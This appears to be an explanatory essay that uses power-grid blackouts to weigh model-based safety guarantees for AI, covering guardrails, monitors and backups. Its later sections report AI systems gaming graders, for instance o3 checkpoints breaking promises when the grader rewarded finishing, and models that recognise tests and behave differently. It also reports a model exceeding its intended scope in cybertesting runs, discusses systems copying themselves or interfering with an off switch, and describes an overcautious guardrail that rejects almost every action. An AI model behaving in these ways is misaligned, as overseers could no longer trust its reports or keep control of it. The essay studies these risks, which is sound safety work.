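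Near misses help more when engineers can separately test whatever stops them from becoming disasters. If an automatic device has to fail before a swing can cause a collapse, and the device has passed 3,000 realistic tests, its chance of failure is at most about 0.1 percent. The bound on collapses from such swings then falls to 1 percent a year. This bound does not cover collapses that begin in some other way.

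Near misses can also expose a bad model. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions for smaller, more common disasters with what happens. A mismatch is a clear warning that the model is wrong. A match is less conclusive because blackout sizes have a heavy tail, and several curves that fit ordinary blackouts give widely different estimates for the largest ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn against basing safety claims for self-driving cars on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over.

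Component tests provide even larger samples, but combining their results usually requires assuming independence. Butler and Finelli imagined three programs that do the same job and vote on the answer, each failing once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, at least two will fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours because the programmers made similar mistakes, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 300. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

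Engineers can test assumptions directly once they have written them down. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating how often each assumption holds and, to be cautious, counting every violation as a system failure. If an assumption holds 99.9 percent of the time, a guarantee that depends on it can't establish a failure probability below one in a thousand unless engineers also show that the system can survive a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making the relevant parts of a world model open to audit or monitoring while the system runs.

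On Spain's grid, for example, an operator could check thousands of times a day whether generators were controlling voltage as Red Eléctrica's calculations assumed. Even a short period of monitoring would have exposed the units that fell short, without waiting for a blackout.

Similar evidence about proofs is scarce. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Such data would give a direct estimate of $P(\text{not }A)$, which Ord and colleagues had to infer from retracted papers.

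## Can a guarantee cover conditions that its model leaves out?

Strictly speaking, a guarantee can't cover conditions that its model leaves out, because a proof about a model applies only to what the model allows. Such conditions can always make the guarantee fail. People who favour model-based guarantees can respond by widening the model to include more conditions, or by adding a backup that limits the damage when a condition outside the model occurs. Grid engineers have long experience with both approaches, and both have drawbacks.

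### Proving safety for a range of possibilities

A model can represent uncertainty in two ways. *Bayesian* uncertainty attaches a probability to each possibility. For example, an engineer might think there is a 2 percent chance that a line can carry only 80 MW instead of 100 MW. *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities. The engineer might know only that the line can carry somewhere between 80 and 100 MW. A verifier can average over Bayesian uncertainty, but it has to check the worst case when the uncertainty is Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both kinds.

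The choice matters in the three-line grid, where identical lines share the load to a city equally. At 180 MW, losing one line puts 90 MW on each of the others, and the city goes dark if either of those is weak. If each line independently has a 2 percent chance of being weak, the probability of a blackout after a line failure is $1-0.98^2$, or about 4 percent. A regulator who accepted a 5 percent risk of blackout per line failure would approve 180 MW. If engineers could say only that the chance of a weak line was between 1 and 10 percent, the risk would be anywhere from 2 to 19 percent. The verifier would have to use 19 percent, so 180 MW would fail the test.

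If the guarantee uses no probabilities, the two surviving lines must be able to carry the whole load at their lowest possible ratings. The table shows the trade-off.

| Line ratings the proof allows for | Losses it covers | Limit with three lines | Lines needed to supply 180 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 MW | Any one line | 200 MW | 3 |
| 80 to 100 MW | Any one line | 160 MW | 4 |
| 60 to 100 MW | Any one line | 120 MW | 4 |
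| Exactly 100 MW | Any two lines | 100 MW | 4 |
| 80 to 100 MW | Any two lines | 80 MW | 5 |

The last row covers both the worn joint and the storm that brings down two lines on shared towers, but it requires either building two extra lines or supplying the city with less than half the power. Getting better information sometimes costs less. If inspectors can show that every line is rated for at least 90 MW, the three existing lines can again carry 180 MW under the single-loss rule, with no new construction.

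A conservative overapproximation can also cover events that nobody could have predicted in detail. If a grid model had allowed any data centre to drop its demand at any moment, a proof about that model would have covered the 1,500 MW loss in Virginia in 2024, even if nobody knew how the data centres' equipment counts voltage dips. The operator would have had to keep enough voltage control ready for all of them to disconnect at once, which might be expensive. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour, partly because an accurate model of a person would itself be a general AI system.

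Overapproximation works well for quantities that engineers know are uncertain, but much less well for parts of the system that they have left out of the model, because they have to choose what to widen. A range of line ratings, for example, does not include a fallen tower. In Spain, a wider range of transmission voltages would not have covered the relays inside power plants, because the standard analysis did not represent them.

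### Six levels of world model

How much a guarantee covers also depends on where its model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The grid examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from their paper.

| Level | World model | What this might mean for a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | A controller trained on old operating records |
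| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts flows |
| 2 | Causal models generated by machine learning, tested by whether they give enough weight to models that people have made | Software that proposes network models, which engineers compare with their own |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A network model that engineers have checked part by part |
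| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical law | A proof that the power-flow equations never exclude anything that physics permits |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that a controller never sends a command outside an approved list |

A control room's network model is probably closest to level 3. Dalrymple's original programme aimed for levels 2 to 4.

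Even a level 4 model can't establish from the laws of physics whether a particular joint is worn. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a perfect model of physical change is not enough, because safety also depends on facts about the starting conditions. Their example is whether a molecule is toxic, which depends on details of human cells. For a grid, the equivalent facts include line ratings, relay settings and the control software in other companies' equipment. Most of the model errors behind recent blackouts concerned such facts, so moving from level 3 to level 4 would have done little to prevent those errors.

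Level 5 avoids the problem by excluding most of what people want from a guarantee. The claim that the city keeps its power can't hold in every possible world, because all three lines fail in some of them. A claim about which commands a controller sends can hold in every world where its hardware works, but it doesn't establish that the commands are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining rigorous models of engineered parts, such as sensors, with looser models of social behaviour. This seems sensible, but if the electricity supply depends on both, a more rigorous model of the sensors can't make up for a wrong model of customer behaviour.

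### Bounding the harm when several theories fit

A verifier could consult many models instead of one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) introduce this idea with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could overlook a real danger. If the committee approves an action only when the member who sees the most risk accepts it, the true risk can't be higher than that member's estimate. The committee can ignore theories that the evidence has made implausible.

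The mathematics makes "implausible" precise. Each theory $\tau_i$ starts with a prior probability $P(i)$, and Bayes' rule updates it to $P(i\mid Z)$ as observations $Z$ arrive. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it, and call the set of kept theories $I^\alpha$. Let $H$ be harm, $x$ the proposed action and its context, and $i^*$ the true theory. If $\alpha < \delta\,P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the following holds at all times and for every action:

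$$P(H\mid x,Z,\tau_{i^*})\;\le\;\max_{i\in I^\alpha}P(H\mid x,Z,\tau_i).$$

A guardrail can then reject any action for which the right-hand side is above a chosen limit. The bound works because the true theory produced the observations, so they are unlikely to lower its probability much. The chance that its probability ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a small enough $\alpha$ therefore keeps the true theory in the set, and the highest harm prediction in the set is then at least as high as the true theory's.

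In the three-line grid, suppose line 1 is weak, but engineers give 97 percent probability to the theory that every line is sound and 1 percent to each of three theories in which a different line is weak. These probabilities don't change during normal operation, because all four theories predict the same measurements. If the grid carries 180 MW and a line chosen at random fails, the true theory gives a two-in-three chance that the city goes dark, because the city keeps power only if the weak line fails. Averaged over all four theories, the risk is 2 percent, so a guardrail that used the average with a 5 percent limit would approve a plan to carry 180 MW. With $\delta$ at 5 percent, Bengio and colleagues' rule requires an $\alpha$ below 0.0005. All four theories then stay in the set, the bound is 67 percent, and the guardrail rejects the plan.

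This improves on trusting a clean record. But the bound requires $P(i^*)$ to be above zero, which means the true theory must be among those considered. If the danger comes from two lines sharing towers and none of the theories includes that possibility, no value of $\alpha$ satisfies the condition and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Even when the true theory is on the list, nobody knows its prior probability, so nobody can confirm that $\alpha$ is small enough. If that probability is one in a million and $\delta$ is 1 percent, $\alpha$ has to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail must then account for nearly every theory that the evidence has not made extremely unlikely, including many that wrongly predict that harmless actions will be deadly.

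Bengio and colleagues saw this overcaution in a simulated game. On each turn, an agent chose among ten options with unknown average rewards, and the game exploded if a reward was too high. The guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to one, it rejected very little, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than simple averaging. These results came under favourable conditions, since there were only 1,024 possible reward patterns, all equally likely at the start, and the true one was always among them.

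They acknowledge that several other problems remain open. Exact Bayesian updating is usually too slow, so a neural network would have to approximate it. An agent might then learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the observations are independent, the probabilities settle on whichever available theories are closest to the truth. The closest theories are those that best predict the observations, which mostly come from ordinary days. If the engineers had left out the weak-line theories, the theory that every line is sound would have matched all the measurements and put the risk of a blackout at zero.

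### Theories that only need to be partly right

Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that the true theory will always be missing in practice, because the real world contains the AI system itself, and a system can't hold a complete description of something more complex than it is. Gelb illustrates how badly learning can then go with an observer who assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from past flips. But the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the observer puts the chance of another head at two in three, and 32 tails follow. More data doesn't help, because each run is twice as long as the last.

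*Infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, is meant to weaken the requirement. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by its worst result within the set. The true distribution has to be in the set, but the hypothesis needn't describe it fully. For example, "Every line can carry at least 80 MW" can be true of a real grid, and an agent can use it as a hypothesis, even though it leaves out the weather, the generators and the customers.

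This helps a great deal with complexity but much less with omissions. If the agent assumes the worst about everything the hypothesis leaves open, it has no reason to prefer one plan to another, because all the towers may fall tonight whatever it does. A hypothesis therefore has to rule out some possibilities to be useful, even though they can still happen.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent of this kind. In one test, an agent repeatedly chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In "risky" worlds, that lever occasionally took away 1,000 points. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that expected only 1 percent to be risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent. The infra-Bayesian agent, which put no probability on the world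 being risky, had a rate of 4 percent, and a Bayesian agent with the right expectations matched it.

When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, but its median loss was 39.6 points, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that expected mostly safe worlds. Choosing the worse lever in a safe world loses 0.4 points on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it about 99 times and the Bayesian agent once. In a separate test, where an unknown process could change the odds at every turn, the infra-Bayesian agent was designed to keep choosing the lever with the better worst case, even if the other lever kept yielding more points.

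Both agents had the trap in their models, and the Bayesian agent's mistake was thinking it unlikely. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about wrong probabilities but none about conditions that a model omits. The agent also handles only single-step choices with a few outcomes. The theory is more advanced in places. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves that in one class of repeated choices, an agent's total shortfall grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Extending this to full reinforcement learning remains an open problem. ARIA funds Kosoy's work as part of *Safeguarded AI*.

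### Monitors, backups and guarantees that expire

The other answer to the objection is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong. In Dalrymple's 2024 design, a high-performance controller runs the system under a time-limited guarantee. A monitor compares incoming data with the model, especially with the assumptions used in the proof. If the verifier can't establish that the main controller is safe, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs worse, but its guarantee covers a wider range of situations. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this arrangement for physical systems and proposes to certify the controller, monitor and backup as a single unit.

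Dalrymple and colleagues apply the idea to self-driving cars. The car must meet a full set of rules for safe and lawful driving in the scenarios that engineers have modelled, but only a smaller core of safety rules in other scenarios. These core rules rest on weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings. There could be several such layers of rules.

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes updating the guarantee as the system learns. Delgrange notes that many existing methods for blocking unsafe actions assume an accurate model of the dangers already exists. In the paper's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model has no data on the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracked where the model had been tested would mark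 the route as uncertified. The paper is a research proposal without experiments, but it addresses the right problem, since a model is least reliable where there is least data.

A time limit on its own achieves very little. If the chance of model error is one in a million per half-hour, the chance of a year without one is 98.3 percent, whether the guarantee is renewed every half-hour or issued once for the year. The gain comes from errors that the monitor catches in time. If it catches nine in ten and the backup always works, the chance of a year without an uncaught error rises to 99.8 percent.

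Acting in time is often the hard part. In the three-line grid at 180 MW, the first sign of the wrong rating comes when another line fails and the weak one has to carry 90 MW. If the weak line takes several minutes to overheat, a temperature sensor could reveal the problem, and the backup could cut off 20 MW of customers, reducing the load on each line to 80 MW. The city would lose a ninth of its supply instead of all of it. But if a relay disconnects the weak line within a second, the monitor records the failure too late for the backup to help. In Spain, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection.

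### How often have grid backups worked?

Power grids have had trusted backups for decades. When customers on an alternating-current grid use more power than the generators supply, the extra load slows the generators and the frequency falls. Under a defence plan, relays measure the frequency and disconnect blocks of customers as it falls past preset levels. The relays need no model of the network and no knowledge of what went wrong, so they are about as close as engineers have come to a safeguard that works regardless of what the operators failed to foresee.

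| Event | Customers cut off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, September 2003 | Automatic cuts during the collapse | Nearly the whole country lost power |
| Continental Europe, November 2006 | About 17,000 MW, affecting some 15 million households | Grid stabilised and reconnected within an hour |
| Britain, August 2019 | Nearly 1,000 MW, about 1.1 million customers | Supply restored within an hour |
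| Continental Europe, January 2021 | About 1,700 MW of large customers | No major loss of supply |
| Spain and Portugal, July 2021 | Some customers | Grid reconnected after about an hour |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Automatic cuts during the collapse | Both countries lost all supply |

In 2006, the continental grid broke up, leaving its western part short of power, and automatic cuts in demand stopped the frequency from falling further. In Britain, a lightning strike preceded the loss of an offshore wind farm, part of a gas plant and many small generators. Together they produced more than the grid's reserves could replace, and cuts in demand, which were part of the plan, made up the difference.

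The response in January 2021 did much less harm. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* reports that a cascade split the grid in two at 14:05. According to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021*, by the Polish grid operator PSE, the customers whose power was cut were large ones in France and Italy that had agreed to this by contract. The Nordic and British grids also automatically supplied 480 MW. By 14:09 the frequency in the north-western part was back to within about 0.1 hertz of normal, and operators reconnected the two parts at 15:08.

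The two Iberian events offer the most useful comparison. According to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, the peninsula lost its connection to the rest of Europe for about an hour in July 2021. Some customers lost power, but the system suffered no major damage. Spain and Portugal had been importing electricity, so the separation caused an ordinary shortage. In April 2025 the peninsula lost the same connection and the same kind of emergency plan activated, but ENTSO-E (2026) explains that the plan could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage.

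Four successes in six cases can't be read as a success rate, because these are prominent events and many smaller disturbances never get a public investigation. The pattern is still informative, because all four successes involved a shortage of power. But the plan can fail even in a shortage, as it did in Italy. Italy had been importing heavily when it lost its connections, so it faced the problem the plan was designed for. Many power stations disconnected earlier than they should have, and the frequency kept falling faster than the cuts could correct it.

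A backup that contains a failure can still seriously harm the people who depend on the system. In Texas in 2021, emergency power cuts probably saved the grid from total collapse, but many people died while the power was out.

### Can a frequency backup stop other kinds of collapse?

A defence plan has no network model, but it assumes that trouble will appear as falling frequency early enough to act on, and that cutting demand will help. These two assumptions amount to a very small world model, and either can fail.

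When lines overload one after another, the frequency can stay close to normal until the grid breaks into pieces. The plan then acts only after much of the damage is done, although it may still save some of the pieces. When a group of data centres disconnects, the frequency rises, and cutting off more customers would raise it further. When the voltage is too high, cutting demand raises it further, as happened in Spain.

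Engineers can add backups for other dangers, such as relays that cut demand when voltage is too low or connect equipment that absorbs reactive power when voltage is too high. Each backup covers another kind of collapse, but someone first has to recognise that kind and work out which action would help. A list of contingencies has the same weakness, to a much greater degree. "Too little power" covers thousands of different causes, so a short list of backups can cover far more than a long list of specific failures.

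Changes to the grid also weaken a backup over time. If a neighbourhood uses 10 MW and its rooftop solar panels produce 6 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting the neighbourhood removes 2 MW of supply from the rest of the grid. Drawing on the events of July 2021, ACER stressed the related importance of keeping generators on local networks connected during a disturbance. A defence plan that worked well 20 years ago may need much larger cuts to have the same effect on a sunny afternoon today, and operators can't learn this by checking that the relays still work.

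The best backup therefore relies on a few simple assumptions that differ from the main controller's, and its owners test them as the system changes. Its action should also be safe in as many situations as possible. A car's backup might slow down and stop the car. A power grid has no equivalent, because switching it off causes the blackout that the backup is meant to prevent.

### Safeguarded AI on the grid so far

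Published results on AI controllers for grids do not yet test these ideas together. ARIA funds the SAGEflex project at PSAL Oxford, which lists two outputs from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method that coordinates many devices, such as electric vehicles and batteries, while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. The other shows that AI data centres, a recent source of grid disturbances, could help steady the grid's frequency by adjusting the power limits on their processors in real time. Both could be useful, but PSAL describes them as advances in control and does not mention a proved bound on the risk of either.

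ARIA had planned a more direct test in the machine-learning part of Dalrymple's original programme. It was meant to show, in simulation, that a controller with a verified bound on its risk could also perform better and withstand trouble better than uncertified alternatives. ARIA cancelled that part and, according to Ammann's thesis, moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and proof.

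Ammann also doubts that anyone can find a direct proof that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. The alternative is a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a *Lyapunov function*. This assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. If the number can only fall as the system runs, and every dangerous state has a higher number than the starting state, the system can never reach a dangerous state. An AI system can search for the function, and a simple program can check it.

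The check again covers only changes that the model allows. A relay that the model omits could disconnect a power station and raise the number. Operators could calculate the number from live measurements. If it rose when the proof required it to fall, they would know that the grid had departed from the model, even if they didn't yet know why. They would still need a backup that could handle the cause.

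## Does the grid record tell us anything about advanced AI?

Grid engineers mostly guard against weather, worn equipment and honest mistakes, none of which involves a deliberate search for weaknesses in a model. An advanced AI system, or a person using one, might look for them. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the grid record applies to AI. Some other differences make AI harder to cover with a guarantee, while a few make it easier, mainly because developers can limit what an AI system does and design it to be easier to verify.

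### Storms don't search for errors

In the three-line grid, one line can carry only 80 MW, although the database lists 100. An operator who sends 150 MW to the city is safe from this error, because losing a line leaves 75 MW on each of the other two. Suppose an AI controller earns more by delivering more power. The model permits 200 MW, so the controller sends 200 MW, and losing either sound line puts 100 MW on the weak one. The controller isn't trying to cause a blackout and has no information about the worn joint, but it runs the grid up to every limit in the model, including the incorrect 100 MW rating.

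Searching through many plans makes this worse. Suppose a model wrongly approves one in a million randomly chosen plans. If an AI system generates a million different plans, there is about a 63 percent chance that the model wrongly approves at least one. That plan may also rank near the top, because a model that leaves out a danger often leaves out the losses it would cause.

Deliberate attacks are worse still. If ten of a large grid's 50 million possible double failures would cause a collapse, a random double failure has a one-in-five-million chance of causing a collapse, but an attacker who knows any one of the ten can trigger it deliberately.

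Critics of formal verification for AI make a similar point about bridges. Defenders had suggested that engineers write their design rules in a formal language so a computer could prove that each new design follows them. The critics replied that design rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to fall could probably satisfy every rule and still build in a fatal flaw. Most of the grid record likewise comes from people who wanted to keep the power on, and the exceptions aren't encouraging. For example, during California's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001, energy traders exploited the market's formal rules, and control-room staff had to cope with the results.

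Developers can reduce the pressure to exploit errors. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. A controller that must supply 150 MW can stop at 150, while one that must supply as much as possible stops only at the model's limits. This helps only if the system's other goals are limited too.

### Learning to please the grader

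Developers train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended or to produce whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't show which it has learned as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

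Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing a coding task.

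A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 percent of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 percent of the time, respectively. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the programming style the grader supposedly rewarded more closely. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have increased the grader's influence in particular.

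These figures don't describe the o3 that customers used, because developers normally add safety training before they release a model. The strength of the trend also varied from task to task. The 9 percent figure shows that the late version usually kept its promise when its documents said that honesty is rewarded. This is a problem for testing, because a model's good behaviour may depend on what it expects the test to reward. Højmark and colleagues also give examples of models that recognised this kind of experiment as a test and changed their answers accordingly.

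The experiment did not involve a formal verifier, but a verifier that accepts or rejects plans is a kind of grader. If developers train an AI system on its verdicts, training would favour plans that pass, whether or not they are safe. A sound proof checker won't accept an invalid proof, so training would instead reward plans that exploit errors in the world model and the specification.

Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, is a real example of this. A program that repeatedly reads certain memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells. A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the program stores. A Rowhammer attack makes that assumption false, although the proof remains valid.

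Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests do even worse against an adversary. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof covers every input that the model allows, including those that no tester would think of. An AI system that recognises a test can behave well until it ends, but it can't use this tactic against a proof. The possibility of an adversary therefore makes the grid record less reassuring about models, but it also makes proof more attractive relative to testing.

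### Failures without a second attempt

Sixty years without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 5 percent a year. At that rate a grid would have about five collapses a century, and engineers could correct their models after each one. If a catastrophe that permanently ended human control had a 5 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be 0.6 percent. Models as good as those of grid operators might therefore be far from good enough for the worst AI risks.

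Most AI failures are survivable, and companies do learn from them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes security tests that had a live internet connection when the company believed they were offline. The connection was an unmodelled condition much like those on grids. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents.

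With advanced AI, though, small failures may not reveal much about the worst ones. Small and large blackouts involve the same physics, and a storm's timing doesn't depend on whether the grid can recover. But Højmark and colleagues describe an extreme possibility in which a model behaves perfectly whenever developers evaluate it and very differently once deployed. A record of minor incidents would contain no sign of such a system.

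AI systems also change quickly. According to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Evidence about one model may therefore be out of date before much of it has accumulated.

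AI developers do have one advantage over grid owners because they can run many identical copies of a system. Suppose a million copies of a model run for four months without a catastrophic failure before a new version replaces them. That is about 333,000 years of combined operation. By the $3/n$ rule, this record implies a failure rate of at most about one in 110,000 per copy per year, which is good evidence about failures that harm a single user.

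But if any one copy could cause a global catastrophe, a million copies failing at that rate would cause nine catastrophes a year. The number of copies cancels out, so the record provides only four months of evidence. Identical copies also share flaws, so a rare condition that makes one fail could make them all fail at once.

### People and institutions

Grid operators can forecast demand from millions of people without modelling any of them individually. If a million households each use 1 kW on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kW, and act independently, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 percent of the average total. This averaging fails when many customers react to the same event, as the data centres in Virginia did.

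An AI system that advises, persuades or negotiates can't rely on averaging, because the outcome may depend on how one person or institution reacts. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues usually handle complicated human behaviour by allowing a set of possible reactions, but that doesn't help much here. If the model includes every possible use of the advice, almost any useful advice could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject it.

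People also adapt to the system. A self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, but if other drivers then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, those miles are no longer good evidence that the car is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume such changes will happen, since powerful AI is likely to create new situations itself. Grids also change with how people use them, but the laws that govern the flow of power stay the same, while an AI system that mainly affects people has no comparable fixed laws governing its effects.

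### Could AI be easier to cover than a grid?

The unfavourable reading relies on failures to prevent collapse across a whole country or continent, which is a very demanding aim. A guarantee can cover much less, and blackouts are weak evidence against these narrower guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues rank safety specifications from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Level 3 consists of hand-written specifications for limited properties. Engineers routinely write specifications of roughly this kind, for example that a robot will not collide with anything or that a drone will stay in a safe region. They have also verified parts of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, on the assumption that aircraft respond correctly to its instructions.

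Narrow deployment also makes it easier to build a record. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) describes how Waymo first deployed its self-driving cars, with safety drivers, in a fixed area of suburban Phoenix that had new roads and predictable sunshine. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

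That distance is close to the 275 million fatality-free miles that would show, with 95 percent confidence, that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. But Skorburg's figures cover injuries, not deaths, and the miles come from a changing system on a growing set of roads. The evidence also comes from driving rather than from proof, so Waymo's record supports starting small more than it supports model-based assurance.

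Keeping a system narrow can be difficult. In 9 of the 43 test runs described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. People may also widen a system's role. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone will soon ask any capable tool which action to take next and connect its answers to a robot. A simple program loop is then enough to turn the tool into an agent.

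Unlike a grid, many AI systems can also be switched off with little disruption. A backup for an AI system could therefore be simpler than a grid's defence plan, and safe in more situations. Someone must still notice the problem while the harm is reversible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's assessment of catastrophic risks from its own models, treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. The advantage of an easy shutdown would shrink if hospitals or power grids came to depend on the AI system, and it could disappear if the system could copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the off switch.

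Nobody designed today's grids so that their safety would be easy to prove. They grew over a century under many owners, and operators still don't know all the relay settings inside other companies' power plants. Defenders of formal verification base much of their case on the difference between systems like this and systems designed to be verified. They accept that no method can verify every possible program, but argue that engineers can choose designs whose safety they know how to prove. For example, if nobody can predict how long a program will search for an answer, engineers can add a time limit and a safe fallback, then prove that the program always finishes in time.

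Large neural networks are a poor fit for this approach. Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a small modern model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact would make the proof easier, but the result might not apply to the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal can avoid the problem by checking what the network produces and leaving the network itself unverified. For instance, a network could design a controller and supply a proof that the controller meets its specification, without anyone needing to understand how the network found the design.

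Some safety properties are much harder to prove than others. In an earlier proposal, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, suggested that machines for making DNA should require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans, and compares it to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Other critics note that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

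Defenders reply that they meant a simpler claim. The machine would make only sequences that a trusted authority had signed, and its hardware would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it. Engineers could plausibly prove something like that, but the proof would not help the authority decide which sequences are safe.

### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds's main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that it moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to spend the effort on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and working out why each possibility would or wouldn't be a problem. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one part of a portfolio and objects mainly to papers that claim too much for it.

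Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way. This seems right about *showing* that a system is safe, but a system can be safe without anyone being able to show it, as some telephone switches apparently were before they had a long record. Strategies also differ in how much they assume. A relay that disconnects customers when the frequency falls relies on far fewer assumptions than a model of the whole grid.

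The Spanish blackout is evidence both for and against model-based safety assurance, because writing down a model makes its contents explicit but doesn't reveal what it omits. Red Eléctrica's model included an assumption about generators, which the company could have checked against measurements. But the standard analysis left out the relays inside power plants.

A list of threats can have omissions too. The formal approach has an advantage, because a proof is incomplete until someone states every assumption it uses. To prove that the three-line grid can carry 180 MW after losing a line, an engineer has to state that each line can carry at least 90 MW. A written discussion of threats might never mention line ratings. But the engineer could complete the proof without mentioning that two of the lines share towers, because it covers the loss of only one line.

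Critics and defenders also disagree about how strong a guarantee has to be. Defenders point out that guaranteed safe AI allows for probabilities and does not promise zero risk. Critics answer that a 1 percent chance of a DNA machine making a dangerous pathogen would not be very reassuring. If that figure is an average over ordinary requests, an attacker who looks for the requests that fail could succeed much more often. A useful bound has to hold for the worst input, which rules out many of the easier ways to get a probability.

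### What do developers rely on now?

Objections to model-based guarantees matter less if the alternatives are no better. Anthropic argues in its report that the risk from *misalignment* (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low for the models it had in July 2026. The argument is a chain of claims, many of which have a rough counterpart in a model-based guarantee.

| Claim in Anthropic's report | Rough counterpart |
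|---|---|
| "Threat modeling is sufficient" | The world model includes every effect that matters |
| Experience with earlier models suggests that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely | A good service record for similar systems |
| The alignment assessment suggests the same | Tests of the model against measurements |
| Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe even so | A backup that works when the model is wrong |

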